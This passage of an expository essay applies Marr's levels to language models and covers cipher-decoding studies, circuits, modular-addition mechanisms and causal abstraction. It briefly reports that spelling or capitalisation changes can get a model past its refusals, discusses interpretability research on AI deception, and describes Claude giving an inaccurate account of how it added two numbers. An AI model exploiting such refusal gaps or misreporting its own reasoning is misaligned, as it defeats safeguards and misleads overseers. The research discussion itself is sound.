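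Patterson's reply works well for Miller and Chomsky's device, in which the grammar and the memory are separate parts. A scientist who knew the grammar could look for the part that applies it and study the memory limit separately. The reply is harder to apply to the imaginary network for "c", because the same sum produces both the rule-like behaviour and the errors. No part of the network would apply the rule perfectly on its own. Whether an idealised theory can guide research on mechanisms therefore depends on how the system is built, which researchers may not know until their work is well under way.

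The disagreement also depends on what people mean by a competence theory. The Brains blog post *Competence, Computation, and Mechanistic Levels* describes it as an idealised account of rules for turning inputs into outputs, which does not necessarily address whether the system follows those rules. Such a theory constrains explanations at lower levels only slightly, and much less than Chomsky's own claim that competence is a state of the speaker.

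### Symbols in the task and in the network

In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) defend a view similar to the Newtonian one. They argue that symbolic systems such as grammar, logic and programming languages belong at Marr's computational level, where they describe the problems that people and language models have to solve. They see neural networks as an increasingly complete account, at the algorithmic level, of how minds approximate those systems.

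Their main opponents are Fodor and Pylyshyn, who argued in 1988 that thought is systematic. Anyone who can understand "dogs chase cats" can also understand "cats chase dogs", as one would expect of a system that rearranges symbols. The networks of the time did not guarantee this. Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that the standard arguments for networks made sense only if networks were accounts of how a brain implements a symbolic system.

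Griffiths and colleagues answer that networks now behave in ways that once counted as evidence for symbols. About 67% of the sentences written by GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had a grammatical structure found in none of its training sentences. By 2025, language models could combine ideas that had probably not appeared together in training, and were increasingly fluent in programming languages. Researchers have also trained networks on many small tasks, each with its own rules to learn and combine. In some experiments, these networks matched people's answers better than purely symbolic models did, because people also depart from the rules.

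These results weaken the inference from systematic behaviour to a symbolic algorithm, but they don't rule one out. Griffiths and colleagues allow that networks may implement symbolic systems or may differ from them completely, and they expect the truth to lie somewhere in between.

They go beyond Smolensky by explaining why a theory made of rules should fit a network. Language models learn from text, computer code and mathematics, all of which have symbolic structure, so training pushes them towards behaviour that a symbolic theory describes. This resembles Marr's "why", since it traces the function to the task. According to Stich, Clark had similarly hoped to explain the systematicity of human thought partly by the effects of learning a systematic public language.

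The explanation is less complete for people than for language models. The models learn from text that people produced, so the symbolic structure of that text still needs an explanation. One possible explanation is that people's minds use symbols. Children also learn a language from an estimated 10 million to 100 million words, whereas large language models train on trillions of tokens. Griffiths and colleagues note that models trained on about as many words as a child encounters are much less impressive. Either people start with stronger tendencies towards rule-like solutions, or they learn more from their experience than a network learns from the same number of words.

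Language models also fail in ways that the symbolic description does not predict. A change in capitalisation, spelling or tone can make a model answer a dangerous request it would otherwise refuse. A defender of the Newtonian view would expect some such failures, but these support the view only if an account of the network's constraints predicts which changes cause them.

Studies of how language models work internally give evidence for both symbols and approximation. Griffiths and colleagues describe a group of components that completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Some components detect that John's name occurs twice, others suppress it, and others copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output. The copying works for almost any content, much as a symbolic operation would, and similar components appear in other tasks. But small changes in syntax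 can break the mechanism, so the rule "give the name that occurs only once" describes it only for a limited range of sentences.

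## Applying Marr's levels to a trained neural network

A cash register's designers build it to add, it does add, and shops use it for adding. Marr's question about what the machine computes therefore has one answer. For a language model there are three candidates:

- the training objective, which for most of the training is accuracy in predicting the next token
- the function that the finished network actually computes, which pairs every possible text with a probability for each token that might come next
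- the task that users take the model to perform, such as counting, translating or answering a question

### How the candidates come apart

In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) report that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when there were 30 letters, but only 17% of the time when there were 29.

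| Candidate | Answer for a list of 29 letters | How to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | A high probability for whatever number follows such a list in the training text | Read the developers' code and the text |
| Computed function | Whatever the network outputs, usually a wrong number | Run the network |
| User's task | 29 | Count the letters |

The choice between them affects what counts as a mistake. Answering "30" is wrong by the standard of the user's task. By the standard of the training objective, it is a poor prediction if the people who wrote the training text usually counted correctly, and a better one if they tended to round. No output is a mistake by the standard of the computed function, because that function includes whatever the network does. Separating a model's competence from its performance therefore requires a standard other than the computed function.

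The training objective also belongs, strictly speaking, to the learning process rather than to the trained network's computation. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, point out that some earlier work applied Marr's levels to learning. In one such analysis, of a network that learns to choose rewarding actions, the algorithm is the learning rule and the implementation includes the network's architecture. This doesn't explain what the trained network represents or what procedure it uses. Still, a system's history can be good evidence about what it does now, and Ku and colleagues use the training objective as such evidence. They start from it because people wrote it down, so it is one of the few things about a language model that researchers understand well.

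### Predicting errors from the training objective

Their main example is a study by McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), *Embers of autoregression*. "Autoregression" here means next-word prediction. In an earlier version (2023), McCoy and colleagues compare the approach to explaining an animal's abilities by its way of life. Clark's nutcracker, a bird that hides thousands of seeds and retrieves them months later, has a better memory for places than the related scrub jay, which depends much less on hidden food. Likewise, a system trained to predict text should do better when the right answer is probable text, even on tasks where probability is irrelevant.

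The argument uses Bayes' rule. When the input is fixed,

P(output | input) is proportional to P(input | output) × P(output)

The last term is how probable the output is before anyone sees the input. Suppose that 30 is ten times as common in text as 29, and that a network's processing of a 29-letter list favours 29 by only four to one. The combined odds are then ten to four in favour of 30, so the network gives the wrong answer. If the list has 30 letters and the processing favours 30 by four to one, the combined odds are 40 to one in favour of the right answer. If the network could count perfectly, it would rule out every wrong number and the frequencies would make no difference.

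McCoy and colleagues describe this analysis as computational-level in Marr's sense because it concerns the problem the network has to solve. They do not claim that the network carries out the calculation. The prediction depends on the training text as well as the objective, since training on text in which 29 was the more common number should reverse the error. The analysis also assumes that the network's estimates are imperfect.

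The 2024 study tested five models on 11 tasks, including decoding shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "cat" becomes "dbu". The decoding procedure is the same for every shift, but some shifts appear in text much more often than others. A shift of 1 is the simplest illustration, Julius Caesar used 3, and people in online forums use 13 to hide spoilers. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with each of these three shifts and fewer than 3% with any of the other 22.

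Accuracy also depended on how probable the decoded message was. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but only 13% of improbable word sequences. In "their names were chanted for security reasons", it replaced "chanted" with the more likely "changed". In one case with a shift of 10, it produced "To be or not to be" instead of a sentence about a university professor, as one would expect if it had extracted almost no information from the input and fallen back on familiar text.

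These errors are also evidence about the algorithm. A system that moved each letter back by the required number of places would do equally well with shifts of 12 and 13. The errors are unlikely to come from not knowing how words are spelled, because GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of 1,000 test words correctly. But the results do not show that next-word prediction in particular is the cause. McCoy and colleagues accept that any system that models the statistics of text would probably favour likely sentences. They did not give people the same tests, and people also find probable sentences easier to process.

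Whether a behaviour counts as an error can depend on the standard used to judge it. Ku and colleagues also compare language models with probability theory, which requires, for example, that the probability that an event happens and the probability that it doesn't add up to 1. GPT-4's probability judgements systematically broke such rules, much as people's do. These are errors if the task is to judge probabilities, but an ideal predictor of human writing might reproduce some of them. Ku and colleagues put both the training objective and the rules of probability at the computational level, although the two can favour different answers.

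### What remains of the effect in reasoning models

GPT-4's scores are now out of date. McCoy and colleagues claimed only that some tasks are harder than others for language models, not that the models can't do the harder ones. When they prompted GPT-4 to decode ciphers step by step, its scores rose substantially, although it still did better on common shifts and probable sentences.

OpenAI trained o1, released in 2024, to work through problems before answering, which made it a stronger test. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tasks with an early version of o1. Its accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. But the difference between common and rare tasks almost disappeared. For instance, o1 was nearly perfect both at the common task of forming acronyms from the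 first letters of words and at the rare task of forming them from the second letters.

A near-perfect score can hide a difference in difficulty, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 sorted the words into alphabetical order more accurately than into reverse alphabetical order. It also did better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12 when the hidden message was improbable. As further evidence, o1 generated far more tokens before answering for second-letter acronyms than for first-letter ones, even though its accuracy was 100% on one and 99.9% on the other. Similarly, the IBM 1620's addition times can reveal a procedure that its answers do not. On three of the five pairs of tasks, however, o1 used about the same number of tokens for the common and rare versions.

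A later study, *Strategy-Induct* (2026), tested a way of writing prompts that give a model an explicit strategy. The prompts helped most with uncommon shifts, which evidently left more room for improvement. They may also have helped there by explaining what to do when a shift runs past the end of the alphabet. The method also improved weaker reasoning models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini on its low setting.

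Those models are well behind the current ones. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) notes that a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026. That result does not show whether improbable answers still require more effort from a language model than probable ones. To find out, researchers would need to test the newest models on tasks hard enough to produce mistakes, or count the tokens the models use.

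McCoy and colleagues conclude that a full analysis has to include every kind of training a system has had. This complicates using the training objective as a starting point, because current models are trained on several objectives in turn, and researchers can know what each one rewards without knowing how much it shaped the model.

### Where circuits belong

Researchers also disagree about the lower levels, and much of the disagreement concerns circuits, which are groups of connected parts that together perform some operation. One example is the circuit that completes the sentence about John and Mary. Researchers can describe both its steps, such as suppressing the repeated name, and its location in particular attention heads, which are parts of a layer that move information from one token's position to another's.

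He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) illustrate Marr's levels with a model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". At the computational level, the claim is that the model completes such sentences grammatically. At the algorithmic level, the claim is that it finds the subject, identifies whether it is singular or plural, and then chooses the verb to match. At the implementational level, the claim is that a certain set of units encodes whether the subject is singular or plural. They recommend that every study state which kind of claim it makes.

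*An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) uses four levels and illustrates them with the recall of facts. The computational problem is to complete a triple such as (France, capital, ___) from a domain of facts. The proposed algorithm gives extra weight to words associated with the subject, with the relation, and with the two together, then adds up each word's weights and picks the word with the highest total. It might work as follows, using invented numbers.

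| Word | From "France" | From "capital" | From both together | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| euro | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Rome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The level below the algorithm describes basic operations and resembles the "mechanisms" that Marr dropped from his scheme. In this example, the operation is a kind of memory in which one list of numbers, the key, detects a pattern in the input, and a paired list, the value, supplies the associated words. The lowest level describes the parts of the network that could hold such a memory, such as the layers that process each token's numbers separately. Identifying these parts makes the proposal testable. If the proposal is right, some keys in those layers should respond strongly to "France", and their values should make words connected with France more probable.

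Davies and Khakzar place both features (the properties a network represents) and circuits at Marr's level of representation and algorithm. They argue that without some interpretation of this kind, the levels apply to a trained network only trivially, because the representations are just lists of numbers and the algorithm is just the sequence of multiplications that turns one list into the next.

| Source | Algorithmic level | Implementational level |
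|---|---|---|
| Ku and colleagues | Representations and processes, inferred from behaviour | Units, circuits and patterns of activity |
| He and colleagues | The steps of a procedure | Units, attention heads and circuits |
| Vilas and colleagues | The steps of a procedure, with basic operations on a separate level | Parts of the network that carry out those operations |
| Davies and Khakzar | Features and circuits | The physical or software medium |

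The choice affects whether finding a circuit counts as finding an algorithm. Vilas and colleagues complain that many studies locate a part that affects the output without specifying what the part does. They cite research on a GPT model in which locating the layers that carry a fact did not reliably show where to intervene to change that fact. A researcher who classifies every circuit as an algorithm could easily miss this gap. If a circuit is only an implementation, researchers still have to work out the steps it carries out.

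How we define an algorithm also affects whether two networks can share one. The three versions of NETtalk had completely different weights but organised information about spelling in similar ways. They might have shared an algorithm if an algorithm is a series of steps, but they could not have if it is a set of particular units and connections.

When circuits occupy the bottom level, the scheme leaves out the hardware that runs the network. This is usually harmless, because the same weights give nearly the same outputs on any suitable chip. But computers round numbers, so two chips that add the same numbers in different orders may get slightly different totals. If two tokens are almost equally probable, that difference can change which one the model produces, and no description of the model's circuits would explain why.

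McClamrock's proposal to ask Marr's questions at every level of a system's organization removes much of the conflict. Units and connections implement the steps for choosing a verb, but they are themselves part of a program that chips implement. Ku and colleagues likewise accept that algorithm and implementation are hard to separate in neural networks, and that some explanations will involve both.

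Angelou (2025), in *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition*, calls Marr's scheme a "leaky abstraction" when applied to language models, a programmers' term for a simplified picture that fails to hide the details underneath. Angelou argues that where to draw the boundaries between levels tends to be a choice that needs defending, and proposes a pragmatic approach. This is reasonable for labelling the levels, but whether a network identifies the subject before it selects the verb is a fact about the network, whichever level we assign it to.

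Marr's levels are useful mainly for exposing questions that a study has skipped. He et al. apply them to deception in AI systems. Researchers have looked for the circuits behind deception but have given less attention to computational questions, such as what counts as lying for a language model and which inputs lead to it. Without answers, a researcher who finds units that are active whenever a model outputs a falsehood cannot tell whether those units are involved in lying, honest error or writing fiction.

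### Language models as theories of human language

A further question for linguists is whether a network that uses language as people do also processes it as people do. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) answer critics of their view that language models are useful to linguistics. They treat language models as model systems that researchers can study to form hypotheses about the human brain, not as replacements for linguistic theories.

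Two replies to them, by Philip Resnik and by Nair and Phillips, use Marr's levels to argue that even if such a study finds a match at the computational level, it does not show that people use the same algorithm as the network. Resnik imagines aliens who learn to produce language by reading everything that people have ever written, and asks why anyone would expect the processes in their brains to correspond to ours. Similarly, sharks and dolphins both catch prey, but sharks can detect electric fields and dolphins use echoes.

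Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, give experimental support for this caution. Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word | context)

Surprisal Theory holds that less probable words, which have higher surprisal, are harder to process. A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. Many researchers test the theory by comparing reading times with probabilities from language models. Some regard it as a computational-level theory that does not depend on how a reader or a model represents the sentence.

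Buxó-Lugo and colleagues compared the predictions of three small models, GPT-2, Pythia and RoBERTa, with people's guesses about how 3,085 sentences would end. One began "The baby's face puckered when she ate something", and people suggested words such as "sour" and "salty". Pythia's probabilities had the highest correlation with people's guesses, about 0.45, but their correlation with GPT-2's probabilities was 0.92.

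The researchers then used the logit lens, which treats the activations of an earlier layer as if they came from the last layer and reads off the words they favour. In Pythia, the probability of people's answers rose gradually from layer to layer, while in GPT-2 the main change came just before the output. On another set of texts, Pythia's early layers favoured fragments of computer code, while GPT-2's favoured common words such as "the". If two networks can agree so closely and still work differently, a network's agreement with people is weak evidence about how people work.

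The lens may exaggerate these differences. GPT-2 uses the same code to read words in and to produce them, whereas Pythia uses separate codes, so Pythia's early layers could hold sensible information that looks like nonsense in the output code. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues themselves think this explains some of the contrast. Their other objection, which does not depend on the lens, is that a computational-level theory in Marr's sense has to specify what a system computes and why that suits its purpose, and a good correlation with reading times provides neither.

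Futrell and Mahowald agree with Resnik that researchers should say which level they are writing about and what evidence would bear on it. They disagree with him about how similar two systems that solve the same problem are likely to be. Networks trained to recognise images have turned out to resemble the human visual system in some ways, and Futrell and Mahowald expect the same of networks trained on language. Resnik doubts the comparison because he thinks language consists of very distinct subproblems. Futrell and Mahowald cite evidence that people process sounds, grammar and meaning together. They add that scientists who study dolphins would learn a great deal from a shark whose brain they could examine, even if it hunted differently.

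Linguists can also use a language model to study what is learnable, even if its algorithm differs from people's. To turn "The boy who is smiling can swim" into a question, a speaker has to move "can", the verb of the main clause, rather than "is", the first verb in the sentence. Futrell and Mahowald describe a 2018 study in which networks trained to form questions learned a rule based on word order. In 2025 other researchers used the same training data with a more realistic training objective, and their networks learned the rule based on sentence structure. This result bears on linguists' long debate over whether children need an inborn preference for structural rules.

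## How networks add: different procedures for one function

Addition is a good task for finding out which procedure a trained network uses, because the right answers are known and researchers can write out several procedures in full before they look inside the network. Mechanistic interpretability explains a network's behaviour by finding the internal features and procedures that cause it. Some of its best-known results concern modular addition, in which numbers start again from zero when they reach a limit called the modulus.

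### Adding angles

A 12-hour clock has a modulus of 12, so nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock. One way to get this answer is to turn each number into an angle, at 30 degrees per hour. Nine is 270 degrees and five is 150 degrees. Their sum is 420 degrees, a full turn plus 60 degrees, which is the angle for two. This method needs no separate step to subtract 12, because a full turn leads back to the same position.

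A network can store an angle as its cosine and sine, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. Two trigonometric identities then give the coordinates of the sum:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

Nine has a cosine of 0 and a sine of −1, and five has a cosine of −0.87 and a sine of 0.5. The identities give 0.5 and 0.87, which are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees.

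Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found a version of this procedure in a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They trained it on addition with a modulus of 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. By their account, the trained network works in three steps:

1. It converts each number into a cosine and a sine at a few frequencies. At frequency *k*, adding 1 to the number turns the angle by *k*/113 of a full circle.
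2. It combines these into the cosine and sine of the angle for *a* + *b*.
3. It scores every possible answer *c* by cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), where *w* is the angle per unit, and adds up the scores from the different frequencies.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the right answer gets the highest score.

With one frequency, the right answer may score only slightly higher than a wrong one. On the 12-hour clock, the right answer to 9 + 5 is 2, which scores 1, while 3 scores 0.87. A second frequency, at which each hour is a turn of 150 degrees, widens the gap.

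| Answer to 9 + 5 | Score at 30° per hour | Score at 150° per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The problem is worse with a modulus of 113, because a cosine is almost flat near its peak. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with 55 + 71, which comes to 126 and wraps round to 13. At the lowest frequency, 13 scores 1 and the wrong answers 12 and 14 score 0.998. The network Nanda and colleagues studied used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, 13 scores 5 and its two neighbours score about −2.

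### Evidence from interventions

Some of the evidence is that 433 of the 512 hidden units in the network's main processing layer had activations that rose and fell in waves, each closely matching a single frequency. This pattern might have been a by-product of training, so Nanda and colleagues also changed the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from its output scores greatly increased its error, while removing any other frequency did not. When they removed everything except the components the procedure uses, the error, which was already tiny, fell by 70%. They also replaced the activations of the 433 units with values from their formulas, and the network's accuracy did not change.

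The evidence is weakest for the middle step. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, point out that Nanda and colleagues could not isolate the part of the network that carries out the trigonometric identities. The results show that the network starts with circles and ends with cosine scores, but leave some room for disagreement about the steps in between.

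### Memorised answers alongside a general procedure

The network did not begin with this procedure. It soon got every training pair right but still failed on most others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new pairs rose quickly to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final procedure, they looked for it in earlier versions of the network. They removed the five frequencies and measured how much worse the network did on its training pairs. They also kept only those frequencies and measured how well the network did.

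| Passes through the data | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | The network memorised the training pairs without using the five frequencies |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | It relied more and more on the five frequencies, but still failed on new pairs |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised answers faded, and accuracy on new pairs jumped |

For about 8,000 passes, the network contained both memorised answers and a growing general procedure. Someone who tested it on new pairs near the end of that period would have concluded that it had only memorised. This stage resembles Clark's rogue view, on which a competence theory is true of only one part of a system.

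Weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks the weights, probably drives the change. The general procedure needs smaller weights than a store of separate answers, so weight decay favours it. The networks did not grok without weight decay or some similar pressure. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, Varma and colleagues developed this into a theory of competition between the two solutions. The theory correctly predicted that a network could "ungrok", or lose its ability to handle new pairs, if training continued on too few examples.

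### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on the same task with a modulus of 59. A standard transformer seemed to add angles as Nanda and colleagues had described, a procedure Zhong and colleagues called the clock. In another network, they fixed the attention mechanism, which normally controls how much information passes from each position, so that it always treated both numbers alike. This network also answered every question correctly, but it seemed to use a different procedure, which they called the pizza.

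The pizza procedure averages the positions of the two points instead of adding their angles. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 7, halfway from the centre to the edge. The midpoint between 12 and 2 lies in the direction of 1, close to the edge. Since 1 and 7 are opposite each other, both midpoints are on the same line through the centre. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on that line, and each of the other answers has its own line. The network can therefore find the answer from the line nearest the midpoint, as if each line ran down the middle of a slice of pizza.

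Adding angles requires the network to multiply numbers together, which its attention mechanism can do. The pizza needs only absolute values, which ordinary hidden units compute easily. The two procedures give each answer *c* slightly different scores:

clock score = cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

pizza score = |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is 0.5 for 9 and 5, which are 120 degrees apart. For 10 and 4, which also add up to 2, it is zero, because they are opposite each other and their midpoint is the centre. The centre is on every line, so a single pizza can't distinguish 10 + 4 from 11 + 5. With a modulus of 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but pairs that are nearly opposite get weak scores. The network compensates by using several circles with different frequencies, since a pair that is nearly opposite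 on one circle may be close together on another.

According to the formulas, the right answer's score should depend on the gap between *a* and *b* in a pizza network but not in a clock network. Zhong and colleagues measured this on a scale from 0, where the score depends entirely on the gap, to 1, where the gap makes no difference. The network with fixed attention got 0.17 and the standard one got 0.85. When they removed all but one circle from each network, the pizza network's accuracy fell to 32.8% overall and to zero at certain gaps, while the clock network's accuracy did not vary with the gap.

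Other networks were harder to classify. Some ran several imperfect copies of the pizza side by side, some may have used the clock on certain circles and the pizza on others, and some did not arrange numbers in circles.

### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm, which they base on the Chinese remainder theorem. For a 12-hour clock, the theorem implies that a number from 0 to 11 is fixed by its remainders after division by 3 and by 4. Nine and five leave remainders of 0 and 2 when divided by 3, which add up to 2, and remainders of 1 and 1 when divided by 4, which also add up to 2. Each sum narrows down the possible answers, and 2 is the only number from 0 to 11 that leaves a remainder of 2 in both cases.

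The moduli 59 and 113 are prime, so they can't be split exactly in this way. According to McCracken and colleagues, the networks use a similar but approximate method. Each frequency favours a set of answers that are close together on its circle, and only the right answer is in all the sets. Clock and pizza networks differ in how they compute the sets. McCracken and colleagues compare the two kinds of network to two programs that search a graph in the same order but store their lists differently. Their theory implies that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Clock networks, pizza networks and simpler ones all fitted this prediction closely.

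Several of the same researchers later questioned whether the two procedures differ even in detail. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) analysed the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. The clock network's combined representation of the two numbers formed a filled disc, as averaging would produce, and looked almost identical to the pizza network's. If the clock network added angles, the representation should have formed a ring. The researchers conclude that the pure clock is possible in theory but does not arise in practice.

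This conclusion is about the middle step, which Nanda and colleagues had not isolated. Their evidence about the circles and the final scores still largely holds. But the networks do differ in some respects, since Zhong and colleagues' measurements of 0.17 and 0.85 are far apart.

Whether two networks use the same algorithm therefore depends on how detailed a description one wants.

| What the description covers | Do the clock and pizza networks match? |
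|---|---|
| The function computed | Yes |
| The use of several frequencies to narrow down the answer | Yes |
| How far the score depends on the gap between the numbers | No |
| The individual weights | No |

Dean found the same looseness in how computer scientists talk about conventional programs. The right amount of detail depends on what needs explaining. The coarser description explains why a few frequencies are enough, even for a large modulus. Explaining why a damaged network fails on 10 + 4 but not on 12 + 2 requires the extra factor in the pizza formula.

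### How Claude added 36 and 59

The networks in these experiments did nothing but add, whereas a language model learns arithmetic as a small part of learning to predict text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a substitute for the model out of 30 million "features", each active for a narrow range of inputs and easier to interpret than a hidden unit. They used the substitute to trace which features led to an answer, then tested their hypotheses by changing the original model.

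For 36 + 59, they found two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the answer: a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 leads to a feature for sums near 92. The other finds the last digit, using a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. Combining the two gives 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5.

The last-digit path resembles the table of single-digit sums used in addition with carrying. But the tracing showed no carry. Instead, the estimate of size makes the first digit 9 rather than 8, as a carry would.

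The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text that does not look like arithmetic. The model uses it to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, since 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. If the model stored sums in a table, we would not expect it to use one component for both a calculation and a citation.

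They also asked the model to explain how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But when they traced the 95 in that same conversation, they found the two parallel paths again. The reply correctly showed why the answer is 95, but did not describe how the model had reached it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that this mismatch arises because the model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people have written, but has to learn to do arithmetic without such guidance.

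The researchers got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they traced only a fraction of the model's computation, so they could have missed a carrying step. They also told the model to answer in one word. A model that writes out the columns before answering may well use what it has written.

### Trigonometry or a bag of heuristics?

Two other accounts of arithmetic in language models seem to contradict each other, although they partly cover the same models. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, all fairly small models with published weights. They found that each model represents a number by its position along a line and on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. On the circle that repeats every 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so the number 36 is at 216 degrees and 59 is at 324. These angles add up to 540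 degrees, or a full turn plus 180, which is the position of 5, the last digit of the sum, 95. On this account, the models use a form of the clock procedure on all the circles.

To test this, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number and replaced its activations for that number with values computed from their formula for the right one. This raised the right answer's score by up to 7.21 points, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the model's own activations for the right number and 3.09 when they used a formula without circles. Their formula therefore captures most of what the model uses. They did not find out how the model combines the two numbers, and they accept that the clock may be one of several methods it uses.

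In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied individual hidden units, or neurons, in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama models. They argue that each important neuron applies a simple rule of thumb. For 226 − 68, for instance, one neuron responds because the result is between 150 and 180, and others may respond because the first number is even. Each neuron slightly raises the scores of the answers that fit its rule, and 158 ends up with the highest total.

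In Llama3-8B, Nikankin and colleagues could assign 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to a rule of this kind. Disabling all the neurons for one rule reduced accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points on the problems the rule covered, and by less on other problems. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. They regard the circular representations as only part of a more complicated mechanism.

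The two accounts differ largely in how they describe the network. A neuron that responds to every sum ending in 5 follows a rule about last digits, and its activity is also a wave that peaks every ten numbers. Claude's last-digit path could likewise fit either account.

The accounts do disagree about how the neurons work together. In a single trigonometric calculation, each neuron contributes a component that the others need, whereas a model that uses independent rules can lose one and still get many of the affected problems right, as happened in Nikankin and colleagues' experiment. But a network with several circles can also lose one and still work, so this result does not rule out the trigonometric account. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) adds that rules of thumb and exact calculation may coexist in one model.

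### Results from 2026

*Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified account of arithmetic in language models as an open problem, but other work from the same year has connected parts of such an account. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February. It does this even though it represents the months, which repeat every 12, in a circle, where adding angles would give the same answer.

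Feucht and colleagues showed this by copying activations between prompts. When they copied the internal result of 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model answered "February". When they copied the internal result of the August question into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. Such transfers from months to sums produced the predicted number, with or without the extra hundred, in over 60% of cases.

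They also found 28 neurons in one layer that do the adding for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. The neurons form clusters, and each cluster computes the sum on a circle with a particular period, such as 2, 5 or 10. This supports the trigonometric account and explains why neurons examined one at a time could look like separate rules. The finding may not extend to all arithmetic, because Nikankin and colleagues found that about 45% of the important neurons for each operation were specific to that operation.

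*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) treats this shared mechanism as a reason to trust the model on new sums, as long as it keeps using the mechanism. That condition matters because the model got only 82% of the month questions right, even when adding 12 or fewer months. Most of its mistakes came when the answer ran past December. For questions it got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the model had still computed the right sum (30 in this example) in 63% of the tests, so it often failed only in turning the sum into a month.

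Carrying matters again when the numbers are longer. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen3-4B, another small model, adds three ten-digit numbers. The model writes the answer from left to right, so it has to estimate each carry before writing the digits to the right. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11. Together they are worth 1.51 hundreds, so the carry into the hundreds column is 1, the whole-number part.

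According to Wen and colleagues, the model represents the full quantity, 1.51, with some random error, and then rounds it down. A small error doesn't change the result at 1.51, but at 1.98 it can push the estimate past 2 and make the next digit one too high. The model's mistakes did cluster near these thresholds, whereas a machine that carried whole digits should be no more likely to fail there than anywhere else.

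## When a network can be said to run a given algorithm

To test rival accounts of how networks add, researchers have copied activations from one prompt into another. The theory of causal abstraction uses this kind of experiment to define what it means for a network to run an algorithm. This definition makes precise Davies's requirement that the causes inside a system match the steps of a theory.

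### Transplanting a value

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2025) treats both the algorithm and the network as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule for calculating its value from the values of others. The algorithm's variables might be digits and carries, while the network's are the activations of its units.

An alignment connects the two models. It gives each variable in the algorithm its own group of units, with no unit in two groups, and a rule that translates the group's activations into a value of the variable. It ignores any units left over. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every matching pair of interventions,

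translation of the changed network's state = state of the changed algorithm

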